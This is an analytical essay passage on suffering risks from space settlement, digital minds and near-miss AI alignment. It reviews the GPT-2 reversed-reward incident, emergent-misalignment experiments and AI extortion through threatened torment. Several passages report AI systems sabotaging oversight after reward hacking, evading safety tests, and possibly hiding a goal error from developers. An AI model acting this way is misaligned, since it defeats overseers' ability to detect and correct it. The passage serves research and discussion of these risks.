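Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduces, and he applies that estimate even to a future that humans control. The figure looks low, if anything. An empty region of space contains no suffering to reduce, so settlers can lower the total only by relieving suffering that already exists elsewhere or by keeping out someone who would cause more. Tomasik says a main reason he remains uncertain is that aliens might otherwise take the same territory. Anyone who believes that the reachable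 universe is lifeless, and would stay lifeless without humans, should put the figure much closer to 100%.

A 70% chance that expansion increases suffering also doesn't settle whether expected suffering goes up. If expansion had a 70% chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30% chance of removing three, it would reduce expected suffering by 0.2 units. Expansion probably couldn't remove that much by relieving wild animals on other planets, since a civilization that captured most of a star's energy could run far more minds than any planet's ecosystems contain. But it could by keeping out a crueler civilization that would otherwise capture the same energy.

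### Factory farms and digital workers

Farming is the clearest precedent for how people treat weaker minds when cruelty is profitable. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms at more than 70 billion by 2025, and the number of chickens at about 200 million in a single day.

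People set up factory farms to produce cheap meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms and that the average life there is probably not worth living, though experts disagree about some species. Most people around the world express concern for farm animals, but indirect questioning suggests they may care much less than they say. Meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years, with exceptions such as Germany, where it fell from 62.8 kg in 2011 to 59.2 kg in 2015.

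Brauner and Grosse-Holz think animal farming will more likely than not shrink or end, because moral concern seems to be spreading and meat substitutes will probably become cheaper than raising animals. Even if they're right, a similar practice could replace it. DiGiovanni imagines a forecaster in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause. That forecaster would have been badly wrong. Anyone who now expects people to treat digital minds well may be making the same mistake.

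Digital workers could end up in a similar position if the law treated them as property. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Suppose one mind in a million would agree to work without rest or pay. A human like that would remain rare, but an employer who could copy a digital one would have no reason to hire any others, and its copies would soon make up most of the workforce. Requiring workers' consent would then protect almost nobody, especially if designers could build the consent in.

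Human groups that escaped oppression often did so by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of this, and Forethought points out that designers could create digital minds that never complain. Some of these minds might enjoy their work, and a view concerned only with suffering would not object to their servitude, though other moral views might. The danger is that other minds might suffer and be unable or unwilling to say so. Bostrom and Shulman therefore recommend against creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

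Bostrom and Shulman also propose rules on who may create digital minds, and inspections of privately owned computers that could run them. The inspector might be a digital mind that has full access to the computer, reports whether it found a crime, and then deletes its memories. Something like this may be necessary because an owner could imprison or torment a digital mind without anyone outside noticing, whereas campaigners can film inside a chicken shed. They offer these proposals very tentatively, as a basis for discussion. The proposals are evidence that people have thought about protections, but not that anyone will adopt them.

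Designers of digital minds can change what those minds feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think designers could avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity. That is much harder for chicken farmers, because hens need space, and space costs money. But if distress made digital workers much better at their jobs, reducing it would cut into profits, as it does in farming.

### Wild animals on other planets

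People could also spread wildlife, either by terraforming (altering a planet until Earth's organisms can live on it) or by directed panspermia (sending microbes to other worlds and letting them evolve). Some enthusiasts consider this a moral duty, while other people doubt that it's feasible.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues against seeding other planets with life. Most sentient wild animals die young, often from hunger, thirst, parasites or disease. A new biosphere would probably repeat this pattern, since its founders would come from Earth and natural selection would shape their descendants. Pain is very effective at keeping animals away from danger, so selection favors it regardless of how it feels. An AI designing its own workers could look for alternatives to pain, but life on a seeded planet would evolve through the same process that produced pain on Earth.

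One informal objection is that anyone who opposes creating wild animals should also want to exterminate those on Earth. The paper answers by analogy that someone can think it wrong to conceive a child they intend to abandon and still not want to kill orphans. Another objection is that wild animals may experience more pleasure than suffering. The paper finds the evidence for this weak. It also notes that people who accept pleasure minus suffering as the standard disagree about how to apply it, for example about whether a turtle's enjoyment of her food makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings. On a strongly suffering-focused view, the balance hardly matters, because a new biosphere adds suffering even if it adds more pleasure.

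If people seeded one planet with life for every thousand stars in the Milky Way, there would be 250 million living planets. With 10^19 insects on each, they would hold 2.5 × 10^27 insects, a billionth of the 2.5 × 10^36 digital minds that the galaxy might support. Wildlife would be the main worry only if digital minds can't suffer. Tomasik thinks terraforming may come too late to matter much, but adds that settlers could turn almost any planet, even one where no animal could live, into computers that simulate wild animals.

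### Extrapolating from today's world

Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled what would happen if humanity colonized space roughly as it is now, with humans, farmed animals and wild animals but no digital minds. They judge average human welfare to be positive. In one American study that asked people how they felt at random moments, the average answer was 65 out of 100. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think farmed animals' welfare is probably negative, and wild animals' welfare is very unclear but potentially negative.

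The model gives a positive result if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative result if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The choice matters because insects have few neurons but are extremely numerous. A simplified example, with inputs different from the model's, shows how the sign flips. It assumes that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and an insect's has 100,000, that the future contains 100,000 insects per human, and that the average insect's life is as bad, before weighting, as the average human's is good.

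| Weight given to each being | Insects that count as much as one human | Combined weight of 100,000 insects | Total per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 860,000 | 0.12 | +0.88 |
| Square root of that number | about 930 | 108 | −107 |

Taking the square root of neuron counts shrinks the gap in weight between large and small brains. A being with a millionth as many neurons as a human gets a thousandth of the weight instead of a millionth, and insects then dominate the total because there are so many of them.

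The positive result is also fragile. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human alive today. At the lower figure, insects would outweigh humans about 116 to 1 in the simplified example even if every neuron counts equally, so the total stays positive only if the ratio of insects to humans falls sharply. They expect it to fall, but say changing this or several other low-confidence assumptions could flip the sign again. Giving suffering enough extra weight would also flip it. In the first row of the table, the total turns negative once suffering counts more than 8.6 times as much as happiness.

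Extrapolating that far may be hopeless anyway. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025), which has not been peer-reviewed, points out that well-known estimates of the value of survival assume people's lives will stay good for between 100 million and 10 billion years. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions declined toward chance within about five years, and some demographers advise against forecasting population more than 30 years ahead. Kruus thinks we may be entirely ignorant of whether the far future will be good or bad overall. If so, he finds, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

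That conclusion makes sense for people who give happiness and suffering equal weight, since equally likely good and bad futures cancel out for them. For someone who counts only suffering, a happy future doesn't cancel a miserable one. If they have no idea whether a vast population would be happy, there is still a large chance of vast suffering, so expected suffering stays high.

### The argument from future preferences

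Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a more general argument for optimism that doesn't depend on present trends. Future people will have very powerful tools, so the world will reflect what they want. They could want what we would want after careful reflection, things we're neutral about, or the opposite of what we want. The last seems unlikely, because very few possible goals are the exact reverse of ours. Even an AI that cares only about paperclips has no particular aversion to happy people.

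Historically, people have caused a great deal of suffering, but mostly because they were indifferent or lazy and seldom because they wanted it. Cruel people also face resistance. If 5% of a society wanted to hurt some powerless group and the other 95% objected, laws would probably stop many of the 5%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future people to spend far more on creating things we value than things we disvalue.

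Competition could erode this concern for others if ruthless groups outgrew kind ones. Christiano replies that selection favors patience over selfishness. Altruists who plan far ahead would also gather resources first and help others later, so they need not grow more slowly than selfish groups. Tomasik accepts the logic but doubts that it will matter much in practice. He says humane values have only mild control over the world now, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

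Like Greenblatt's objection to Barnett, this argument is stronger for happiness than for suffering. On many views, the happiness of minds created to be happy might outweigh the misery of a large workforce, but it adds nothing on a view that counts only suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly conclude that the expected value of colonizing space is negative only on views that focus relatively strongly on suffering.

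People with harmless goals can also do harm. Conservationists and people who worry about wild-animal suffering may disagree completely about whether to save a forest, even though conservationists have nothing against happy animals and the other group has nothing against ecosystems. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who give this example, add that such disputes leave a lot of room for compromise, since neither side wants what the other most dreads. With good enough biotechnology, people might keep the forest and change its animals so that they suffer less.

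### Whether moral views would converge

The optimistic argument relies on future people reaching values close to those we would reach ourselves. Forethought gives reasons to doubt this. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so present agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after much more of it. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People also agree on goods such as health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who wants as much pleasure as possible and a person who wants satisfied preferences may start to want quite different worlds.

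Moral progress might not continue. Liberal values may have spread through historical luck, and would have spread less if Germany had won the Second World War. They may have spread because societies that held them did better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labor has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted them to trade and avoid war. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further progress in a world run by advanced AI.

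The outlook for preventing suffering is a little better than this suggests. Agreement that torture is bad seems more stable than agreement about what an ideal world looks like, and would probably survive a lot of reflection. But people who agree about torture can still disagree about who is capable of being tortured. Someone who thinks software can't feel anything, for example, would see nothing cruel in running a billion copies of a program that suffers.

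### Deciding later not to expand

If settling space would be a mistake, later generations might realize this and choose not to do it. Extinction would remove that choice, so the "option value" of keeping it is a reason to favor survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine this argument carefully and conclude that it gives only limited support for survival.

Later generations could prevent expansion only if they had good values and an accurate idea of what expansion would be like, gave up large economic gains for moral reasons, and stopped every group among them from launching probes. Meeting some of these conditions isn't enough, because even a wise civilization will expand if there is one launch site it can't control.

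To illustrate the problem, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assign made-up values to four equally likely cases. In each case, the people in control are either good or indifferent, and careful reflection supports either a suffering-focused view or one that also values happiness.

| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can stop |
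| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

The option to stop raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, but it removes only 10 of the 115 units of harm. This is because the people who cause the other 105 don't want to stop, and cruel rulers wouldn't want to either.

In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate option value at 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the future's value runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If later generations were guaranteed the power to cancel every bad future, that power would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times as much, assuming the possible values follow a bell curve centered on zero.

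The option's value also depends on what a person is unsure about. Someone who can't decide whether suffering should get priority might reasonably leave the question to better-informed descendants, but waiting offers much less to someone who has settled on that priority and fears that descendants won't share it. Tomasik is in the latter position. He expects that if people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

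*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* points out that people who hold off on seeding a planet can always do it later, whereas a thriving biosphere could be almost impossible to undo. That is a good reason for survivors to wait, but they might not, since every generation would have to make that decision again and it would take only one to launch.

### Rescuing beings elsewhere

A human future could still reduce total suffering if people relieved enough of it elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that relief would be about twice as large as deliberate harm if people put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into directly opposed ones. At DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1, harm would exceed relief. For the two to be equal at that ratio, the chance that the universe already contains beings people would care about would have to be about 44%, rather than the 20% that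 Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Suppose settlers find a planet of starving animals, feed them, and then fill the rest of the star system with new living things because they love life. Most people would call the whole project altruistic. DiGiovanni thinks that adding the new living things could make such a project harmful overall, and he sees no reason to think that careful reflection would lead people to favor spreading life.

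Tomasik's doubts are more practical. Nobody has found alien life, and any that exists may mostly resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might insist on leaving alien habitats alone, and other people might refuse to pay for a rescue unless there was something to mine. He also thinks small capsules that start life would be easier to send out than probes that relieve suffering. But mining could reduce suffering by accident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say humanity's main effect on wild animals on Earth so far has been to shrink their populations by destroying habitat.

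The beings in need of help might not be animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention panpsychism, the view that even basic matter has some kind of experience, and suggest that most of the benefit may come from possibilities nobody has thought of yet. But even if people came to care about new kinds of beings, they might not treat them well. Tomasik argues that people who cared about sentience in physics would more likely try to make matter livelier, which he would oppose, than calmer.

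Very little harm from side effects, which the estimate mostly leaves out, would reverse even the optimistic result. Suppose a tenth of a civilization's resources goes to altruistic and directly opposed projects, and the rest goes to ordinary business. At 40 to 1, relief exceeds deliberate harm by 2.5% of that tenth, or 0.25% of all resources. The side effects of ordinary business would cancel this gain if they did as much harm as spending 0.25% of all resources on deliberately creating suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that self-interested spending is neutral on average for beings already out there, but this leaves out any digital workers the spending creates.

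### "Better Futures" and its critics

Concern about the quality of a human future has also grown among people who don't focus on suffering. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", how good the future is if we avoid that loss. He supposes, for illustration, an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, at the same 80% chance of survival, would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He concludes that work on quality is comparable in priority to work on survival, but not clearly a higher priority, because it may be much harder to do.

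MacAskill estimates that, given survival, the future's expected value is 5–10% of what it could be. This low number mostly reflects missed opportunities rather than widespread misery. A peaceful, happy civilization that never left Earth could score close to zero on this scale. But a positive average doesn't rule out terrible outcomes. If half of surviving futures were worth 50% of the best feasible one and half were worth −30%, the average would still be 10%.

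*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the series on this point. One of the essays models the future's value as several factors multiplied together, each between zero and one. Five factors at 0.6 give a future worth about 8% of the best, so a civilization can do fairly well on everything and still lose most of the value. But because multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, even the worst future in this model is slightly better than an empty universe. The model therefore leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, which are the ones that people focused on suffering worry about. The critic calls this a major mistake, because people could easily create such futures.

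The same critic thinks MacAskill understates what follows from his own reasoning. With 200 factors averaging 0.8, a typical future would be worth about 4 × 10^−20 of the best, and improving quality would be astronomically more important than survival. This could equally be a reason to distrust the model, since its result depends so heavily on how many factors someone lists.

MacAskill says s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how much anyone can do about them. He tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. He suspects that work on making good futures better is generally more valuable than work on s-risks, though he's far from certain. One of his reasons is that many people who work on s-risks have come to doubt that they know how to reduce them.

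Under MacAskill's weights of 4 and 10, a future can contain a good deal of misery and still be good on balance. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, a weight of 4 makes a population good on balance as long as fewer than 20% of its members suffer. The limit falls to about 9% at a weight of 10, and to about 1% at 100, Gloor's rough cut-off for a downside-focused view. A civilization in which 5% of minds were miserable digital workers would therefore be well worth having at either of MacAskill's weights, but far worse than an empty universe at a weight of 100.

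## If an AI ends up almost aligned

Partial success at alignment could be worse than complete failure. An AI that only makes paperclips has no reason to create happy people, so any suffering it causes is a by-product of its factories and simulations. An almost aligned AI may create minds on purpose. If its makers ask for a galaxy full of happy beings and make one mistake, it could fill the galaxy with unhappy ones. People who worry about this call it a near miss, meaning that the AI has almost the intended goals but an error makes the result unusually bad.

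In the earlier single-galaxy example, the indifferent AI had 2.5 × 10^26 sufferers. A near-miss AI that filled the same galaxy to capacity, with one mind in a thousand suffering, would have ten million times as many. It would also have a thousand times as many as an equally large human civilization in which one mind in a million suffers.

Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) traces the difference to the AI's goal. In a near miss, the AI may be trying to make the beings that suffer, so it has a reason to make as many as it can.

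### How a small error could do this

The simplest case is a reversed sign. In *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines an AI that contains a perfect description of human values, a function *V* that scores every possible future. Its makers tell it to maximize *V*, but a cosmic ray strikes its memory and changes *V* to −*V*. The AI now seeks the future people would rate lowest, and a more accurate description of their values helps it find that future.

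Tomasik calls this a toy example and says error-correcting memory could deal with the cosmic ray. He worries slightly more about human slips. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake Google security warning. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. One of them meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into the account. Neither the correct reply nor a string of random letters would have done any harm.

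An AI could aim to increase happiness but define it wrongly. If it learned to recognize happiness from people's smiles and what they say about their lives, it might build minds that smile and report contentment whatever they feel. In Tomasik's version, the AI misunderstands happy minds only slightly, but it builds abnormal brains that may suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He expects far less suffering per mind than if its goal had the sign reversed, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering. But it would repeat the mistake in every galaxy it reached.

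A goal of "as many happy minds as possible" could also go wrong because it favors quantity. Suppose a mind with a rich and secure life needs ten times as much computing power as a minimal one, and the AI counts any mind that passes a simple test as happy. The AI would build ten minimal minds in place of each rich one, and their lives could be bad in ways the test doesn't check. Gloor describes a similar failure, in which a loophole or side effect turns conditions meant to be good for humanlike beings into bad ones.

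Finally, developers could lock in the AI's moral circle too early. If they built in the view that only humanlike minds can suffer, the AI might ignore insect-like digital minds, animals in nature simulations that people run for their beauty, or characters in virtual reality games. Gloor points out that an AI with a random goal would be just as indifferent to these minds. But it would probably create fewer of them because, unlike people, it wouldn't value creating sentient beings. People can widen their moral circle later if they keep control, but an AI with fixed goals might prevent that.

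Extending moral concern to animals first isn't always safer. If its goals were later reversed, an AI that cared about insects would torment insects as well as people. Even without a reversal, concern for animals could increase the damage. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate roughly 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. If a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's, a galaxy of badly designed cows would be 2.8 times as bad as a galaxy of badly designed people.

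### Whether more alignment work raises the risk

Tomasik gives a calculation in which making an AI care about suffering seems dangerous. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, but the same AI with its goal reversed would create nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI this concern increases expected suffering.

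This problem is much smaller for people who want more of something rare, such as happiness. An AI that tried to minimize happiness could destroy only the happiness that would otherwise have existed, which might be a tiny fraction of what was possible. Suffering is also rare compared with what is possible, so people who want less of it have little to gain from an AI that minimizes it and a great deal to lose from one that maximizes it.

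Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering does harm overall. He suspects it is quite positive, at least among people who can research these questions, but is less sure about explicitly building it into an AI. The one-in-a-million threshold depends entirely on an invented figure for how much suffering the future would otherwise contain. If that figure were a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand.

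According to Tomasik, alignment research as a whole first raises the risk of a near miss and then lowers it. The risk would be about zero with no alignment research, because AI would have goals unrelated to human values, and zero again with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so further research increases the risk if the world is still short of the peak and reduces it if the world is past it.

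Current practice gives some reason to think the world is not at the far left of the curve. Language models learn from human writing, and companies want them to understand what customers mean, so developers will probably aim at something close to human goals even without extra safety research. In that case, research that improves their aim should mostly help. But an AI closer to human values might also be more likely to create minds, so the risk could keep rising for some time.

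The curve also treats alignment as one quantity. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an entry on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this assumption. It argues that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could behave well for many different reasons. Two AIs that are equally "close" to human values may therefore fail in different ways. An AI that mostly understands happiness but miscounts it could create billions of miserable minds, while one that likes the shape of human faces might create none.

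### The reversed reward at OpenAI

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign while training GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was adapting the model to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as a positive tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the method. People saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second model to predict which text people would prefer, then trained GPT-2 to write text that this model scored highly.

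A model that chases a score without limit soon produces nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty:

reward = predicted human rating − β × drift

"Drift" measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of the original GPT-2, and β sets how much this matters.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained toward negative sentiment while still writing natural English. OpenAI had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only such text.

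The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI suggested letting any rater who saw something wrong stop the training, an idea modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers halt the production line.

The incident has the same structure as Tomasik's example. The raters had clear instructions about the worst kind of text, which gave the reversed reward a clear target, and the model could reach that target because it could still write English. But the model only added about 24 tokens, or word fragments, to short passages. It had no plans and could not resist correction. The bug shows that a competent team can reverse an objective without noticing for a whole training run, but not that a team could do this to an AI capable of taking over.

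### Narrow training that produces broad harm

More recent experiments involve a less obvious kind of error. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed a wish to control people when asked about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

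The researchers also trained comparison models on secure code and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that neither kind of training produced the effect. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then tested the models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect answers in any of the eight areas made the models broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. One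 model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad advice about extreme sports, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after training. They found a pattern that they labeled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers. It too became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries very little information. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be activating a representation the model already has.

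The effect is less general than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, running each experiment twice with different random starting points. Only two models became significantly more misaligned from insecure code both times, and both were large (235 billion and 671 billion parameters).

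Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment came late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. *Persona Features* found that about 200 harmless examples could also suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery was mostly due to a difference in the length of the training answers. After removing that difference, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

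### What this says about a superintelligent AI

The most important finding for the near-miss argument is that the faulty training pushed some models towards acting like a recognizable villain, rather than only making them incompetent. Tomasik's reversed-sign case needs an AI that has a good idea of what people consider terrible and could start to aim at it. Language models have that knowledge, and the experiments suggest that a narrow error can sometimes partly produce the aim.

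This is still very far from a universe of suffering. Even the affected models gave harmful answers only some of the time, and nothing suggests that they pursued one goal across different conversations, let alone the goal of maximizing suffering. The training data was also bad on purpose. In the most realistic test by Wang and colleagues, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. The link with model size might be a reason to worry about more capable systems, but it rests on only two consistent cases among the open models.

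These experiments also don't test the near misses in which an AI creates minds that turn out to be miserable. A well-meaning AI with no trace of a villainous persona could make that mistake.

### Whether most near misses would be so bad

Gloor uses "aligned-ish AI" for the whole range of outcomes that alignment work makes more likely, from very good to neutral to terrible. He thinks the vast majority of the flawed outcomes would contain no more suffering than an ordinary misaligned AI would cause, and that only a particularly unfortunate kind of failure would make the future exceptionally bad. For example, a garbled description of happiness would more often match something that feels nothing than something in agony.

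Tomasik also says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that builds badly designed minds might still know enough about human values to avoid the worst torture, whereas a paperclip maximizer would run a simulation full of agony if it were useful. An AI that misunderstood sentience might also create much less of it than an aligned AI would. But outcomes close to those of an AI with the sign of its goal reversed could be so extreme that they account for most of the expected suffering, even if they are very unlikely.

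Critics add that developers would probably notice a severe error. An AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended goal would behave badly, or learn nothing, long before it could stop anyone from switching it off. This is a good reply for systems whose abilities and goals develop together, but it is weaker if developers give a new goal to an AI that is already highly capable, since the AI might then have a reason to hide the error and the skill to do it.

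Testing may also miss errors that appear only in some situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data. Models could then pass the standard tests and still become broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the original unsafe data. These methods reduced the overall rate of bad behavior but made the remaining misbehavior harder to find.

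A moral circle fixed too early would be even harder to notice. If developers don't believe that a certain kind of program can suffer, their tests won't catch an AI that ignores such programs.

### Keeping designs far from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes designing AI so that no simple error could produce a "hyperexistential" outcome, meaning one worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximizes *V*, a complete description of human values, would minimize *V* if a single sign were flipped. He therefore wants early systems not to contain *V* at all.

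One might try to keep *V* and add a decoy. Yudkowsky considers an AI that maximizes

*U* = *V* + *W*

where *W* treats a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst thing that could possibly exist. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. The trouble is that an intelligent AI would see that such paper is a threat only because *W* mentions it. It would have a reason to leave *W* out of any successor it built, and the protection would disappear. Yudkowsky suggests a decoy event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that the AI would have a reason to keep caring about it, but he prefers a different approach.

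He would build an AI for limited tasks that avoids having any large effect on the world unless its operators have approved it. The AI wouldn't need a list of fates worse than death, because it would avoid them along with every other large unapproved effect. If it learned from labeled examples, people could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign of its goal might then lead it to kill everyone, but would not direct it towards torture.

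Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can keep a powerful AI far from ordinary catastrophe, since anything able to save the world is a small change away from something able to destroy it. He compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 and is one error away from giving −34. People try to prevent the error. But outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller set of possibilities, so he thinks designers can keep an AI well away from them.

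His proposal is harder to apply to language models, which read about torture and cruelty during their initial training. Removing some of that material may not be enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues that compared four versions of the initial training data. Models from all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that were least misaligned beforehand. Any AI that understands people will probably know what they fear most, so separation would have to keep that knowledge out of the AI's goals.

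Gloor also thinks early AI designs should not try to specify human values in full. He favors systems that let people correct them, which would leave more time to find mistakes, and fail-safe measures such as a simple backup goal in case the main one fails. Such an AI would be much less likely to produce a near miss, but it would leave decisions about factory farms and digital workers with the people who control it.

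## If suffering is inflicted on purpose

An indifferent AI causes suffering only where suffering is useful, so much of it might be mild. Someone who wants a mind to suffer, or wants others to fear that it will, would pick the worst experience available. Suffering inflicted on purpose could therefore be much worse per mind. It could happen if one powerful AI used the threat of suffering against another, or if an AI obeyed cruel or fanatical people.

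### Why caring about suffering invites threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk warned in its 2016 essay that when only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other can extort it by threatening to bring about something terrible. Suppose an aligned AI whose makers care about suffering shares the galaxy with a misaligned rival that wants only paperclips. The rival demands some star systems worth 4 units to each side, and threatens to create a huge number of digital minds and torment them if the aligned AI refuses. To the aligned AI, the torment would be as bad as losing 20 units. The rival would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat, because doing so would tie up computers that could be planning paperclip factories.

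| What happens | Aligned AI | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The rival threatens and the aligned AI gives in | −4 | +4 |
| The rival threatens, the aligned AI refuses, and the rival carries out the threat | −20 | −1 |

If the aligned AI is sure that the rival will follow through, it does better to give in. An AI that didn't care about suffering would lose nothing by refusing, so this threat would be useless against it. Greater concern also makes doubtful threats more effective. In the example, giving in is better whenever the rival is more than 20% likely (4/20) to follow through. If the torment counted for 400 units instead of 20, a chance just above 1% would be enough.

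An aligned AI could add to the risk. If a powerful AI cares about suffering, its rivals have a reason to cause suffering to put pressure on it. Two misaligned AIs that wanted different kinds of paperclips might fight, but neither could pressure the other this way.

### How a threat comes to be carried out

Clifton (2020) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that carrying out a threat is wasteful even for the threatener. In the example, a rival whose threat has been refused gets 0 if it backs down and −1 if it carries out the threat. It should therefore back down, and an aligned AI that knows this should refuse.

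The rival can avoid this problem by committing itself in advance, perhaps by building a machine that starts the torment automatically unless the star systems change hands. But the aligned AI can also commit to never giving in. If the rival learned of that in time, it wouldn't make the threat. The worst outcome happens when both sides commit before either learns what the other has done. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each has a reason to be the first to throw out the steering wheel where the other can see.

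Being somewhat firm may be worse than giving in. Let *r* be the probability that the aligned AI refuses, and suppose the rival knows *r* and always follows through. Then

rival's expected gain from threatening = 4(1 − *r*) − *r* = 4 − 5*r*

The rival expects to gain from a threat as long as *r*, the probability that the AI refuses, is below 0.8. Each threat causes an expected 20*r* units of torment. If the AI always gives in, there is no torment, but the rival can rob it repeatedly. If it refuses 70% of the time, each threat causes an expected 14 units. If it refuses 90% of the time, there is no torment because the rival doesn't threaten it.

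Clifton uses the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational states go to war: they can't trust each other to keep a settlement, they have private information and gain by misrepresenting it, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. A simulated war can solve the last problem. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10, each would suffer losses of 3 in a war, and one has a 60% chance of winning. The expected value of fighting is 3 for the stronger country and 1 for the weaker. If both trust a computer simulation of the war and let it decide who gets the territory, the same odds give them expected values of 6 and 4.

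That leaves trust and private information. Advanced AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, which would make promises easier to check. It would also make reckless commitments more tempting, because a commitment can only pressure the other side if they can see it.

### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

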